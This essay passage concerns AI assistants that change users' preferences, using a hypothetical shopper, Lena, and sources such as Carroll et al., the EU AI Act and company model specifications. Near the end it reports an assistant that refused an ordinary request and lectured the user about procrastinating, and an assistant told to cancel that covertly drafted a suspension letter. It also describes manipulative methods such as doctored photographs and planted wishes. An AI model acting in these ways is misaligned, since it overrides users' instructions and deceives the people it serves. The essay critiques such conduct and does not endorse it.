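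Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back:

D(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that has happened, and θ(T) is what she prefers at the end. This limit is useful because it counts regret, which a measure of momentary satisfaction would miss. But the assistant has helped shape the standards Lena judges by. It can win her approval by giving her better evenings, or by changing her standards until she approves of whatever it did. Bounded influence reduces this danger by limiting how far her standards can move, though a small shift may still change a close verdict.

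Kanwal and Tran also argue that a system should not increase the factual errors on which people base their preferences, and that it should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The first constraint would stop the assistant from lying to Lena about her savings, but not from telling her truthfully how much her colleagues would admire her restraint.

### Counting every standard she might have

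Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

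In their model, a person's cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what happens. The assistant's actions change both the world and the person's state, so the same event can get different scores, and designers have to decide which scores count.

One option is to add up the scores the person gives at each step. In an example from the paper, Bob would at first score being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but would score it at +100 once he believed them. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total will always turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step.

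Another option is to use only the final state, as reflective endorsement does. Carroll and colleagues think this gives a system even more of a "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores their earlier judgements entirely. Using only the initial state would stop people from outgrowing their first opinions. It could also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, but when an assistant helps him become one, he hates it.

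Their own test gives every standard a veto. A policy, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation, is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every state θ the person could reach

where EU(π, θ) is the total score that someone in state θ would be expected to give to policy π. In other words, the policy must be no worse than doing nothing by every standard the person might come to have. If several policies pass, the designers should choose one that cannot be improved by one standard without getting worse by another.

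Suppose Lena can choose between no change, a gentle programme of questions and information, and a severe programme that shames her for months. "Later Lena" is the person she would be if she had lost interest in clothes, and she scores all three options by the standards she would have then. The scores are invented.

| | Earlier Lena | Later Lena |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 3 |
| Gentle programme | 6 | 8 |
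| Severe programme | 2 | 9 |

If only later Lena's scores counted, the assistant would choose the severe programme. She gives it 9, perhaps because it has taught her to despise people who care about clothes. But the severe programme fails the test of Carroll and colleagues because earlier Lena gives it 2 and no change 5. The gentle programme passes because earlier Lena gives it 6 and no change 5, while later Lena gives it 8 and no change 3. Doing nothing always passes the test, but the assistant should choose the gentle programme because both Lenas prefer it.

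The result depends on when the company starts measuring. If the assistant has spent six weeks making remarks about Lena's parcels, earlier Lena's 6 may be partly due to those remarks. Suppose she would have given the gentle programme only 4 before they began. The programme would then fail the test if the company measured from before the remarks and pass if it measured from after them, so a company that wanted it to pass would have a reason to start late.

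The main objection to the test is that it favours inaction. It counts every state that Lena could reach, even unlikely ones. She could conceivably become a fashion buyer who lives for clothes and would score no change at 7 and the gentle programme at 4. That possible Lena would veto the programme, even though the other two Lenas prefer it. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings only inaction will pass, and Kanwal and Tran expect the same in practice. Later Lena scores inaction well below both programmes, so it is not harmless.

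A Buddhist might reply that a standard produced by craving should not be able to rule out a change. That would permit the gentle programme, but the test would no longer be neutral, because somebody would have to decide which of Lena's possible standards came from craving. One of the eight options Carroll and colleagues compare is to privilege one standard, which they point out requires a moral choice. That choice can't be settled mathematically, since they show that the same numbers can describe an influence that seems sinister or one that seems welcome, depending on the story told about it. The table would be the same whether later Lena's 8 came from understanding her evenings or from becoming proud of her self-control.

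### A say in how one changes

The scores also leave out how the change happens, which Lena may care about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they are formed. Lena could want to lose her interest in clothes and still object to losing it through shame or doctored photographs. Someone else might want the same result and accept any quick method.

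An assistant could therefore ask Lena which methods she accepts. This respects her more than a fixed list of approved methods would, and it requires no Buddhist doctrine. But her answers may conflict with her other wishes. Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. By the same reasoning, a mild dislike of reminders need not outweigh a strong wish to sleep. Her answers may also come from craving, for example if she asks for a public scoreboard because she expects to win.

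Some evidence suggests that people dislike AI influence in general. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to the PRISM survey, in which English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. In 18% of the answers, people opposed AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, which was the most disliked trait in the study. About 1% wanted AI to have influence.

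The category is broad, and many of these people were objecting to political bias rather than persuasion. But the survey did not ask about influence, so the other 82% may dislike it too. Some people wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". None of this shows how respondents would feel about influence they had asked for, which is Lena's situation.

### Rules now in place

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these methods. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of its Article 5, which banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The version adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant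 harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

Because of the words "or the effect", a company can't escape the ban just by saying that it meant no harm. But the ban requires significant harm, which excludes most of what an assistant might do to Lena. If it dulled her photographs and she bought fewer coats as a result, she would have been deceived, but probably not significantly harmed. Streaks would be even less likely to fall under the ban.

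Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is stricter about methods. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. These rules clearly exclude the doctored photographs. They might permit a truthful remark that Lena's sister would be impressed, because the appeal to self-interest would be accurate and arguably relevant. The Buddhist limit would exclude the remark because it appeals to Lena's wish for admiration.

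The constitution also accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This test is more demanding than asking whether they like it at the moment, but like other forms of reflective endorsement, it is weak if Claude has shaped the standards they reflect with.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, mainly address the risk of an assistant with aims of its own. They forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically or hiding relevant facts. Remarks designed to plant a wish in Lena would probably break this rule. The rule applies less clearly to a streak counter that she asked for, because then the agenda is hers.

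### Openness, scope and withdrawal

Good rules about consent already require the assistant to be open about its methods, stay within what Lena asked for and stop when she tells it to. They would exclude the planted wish, the doctored photographs and the filter that expanded without her being told. These rules don't depend on any view about which desires are good, and people who have never heard of the Buddhist idea of craving can agree to them.

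The Buddhist distinction adds most where a method satisfies all of these rules. A streak counter can be completely open, concern only evening shopping and disappear as soon as Lena says so, but it could still leave her as anxious about her record as she used to be about coats. Checking only openness, scope and withdrawal would miss this, whereas someone who knew the distinction would ask what was now keeping her away from the shops. The distinction also gives a reason to avoid a truthful appeal to vanity, which rules against deception would allow.

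This is a real but fairly narrow addition, and not everybody will think it an improvement. Lena may know that streaks play on her pride and prefer them anyway, because they are fun and work. The assistant could warn her about the risk once and then let her choose. If it refused, it would put a Buddhist view of her good ahead of her own, even though she had asked for its help.

The distinction adds little about withdrawal and could even make it less secure. An assistant that has recorded Lena's wholesome wish may treat a later instruction as mere craving and resist it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of AI assistants behaving somewhat like this. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts, and it told the user they were procrastinating.

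Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people to see what happens when an assistant acts on its own idea of what a user wants. Fewer people completed the task when the assistant openly resisted an instruction. When it was told to cancel but quietly wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead, 75% of people sent the letter. Most of them may have come to agree with the change or not minded it, but 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. An assistant could do the same to Lena by adding a coat to a wish list when she had told it to order the coat. The rule that it must obey "stop" therefore has to take priority over any judgement about which of her wishes is wholesome.

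The distinction goes further than the usual rules on when the help should end. Consent can have an end date, but Lena can renew it indefinitely, and a company that charges by the month earns more if she does. Payutto describes parents watching their toddler learn to walk. They stay close in case she falls, but they do not carry her everywhere, because they want her to manage by herself. He calls this equanimity and regards it as the highest form of wishing someone well. An assistant that followed this model would ask fewer questions as Lena learned to recognise the urge without its help, and it would suggest that she stop using it before she thought of stopping herself.
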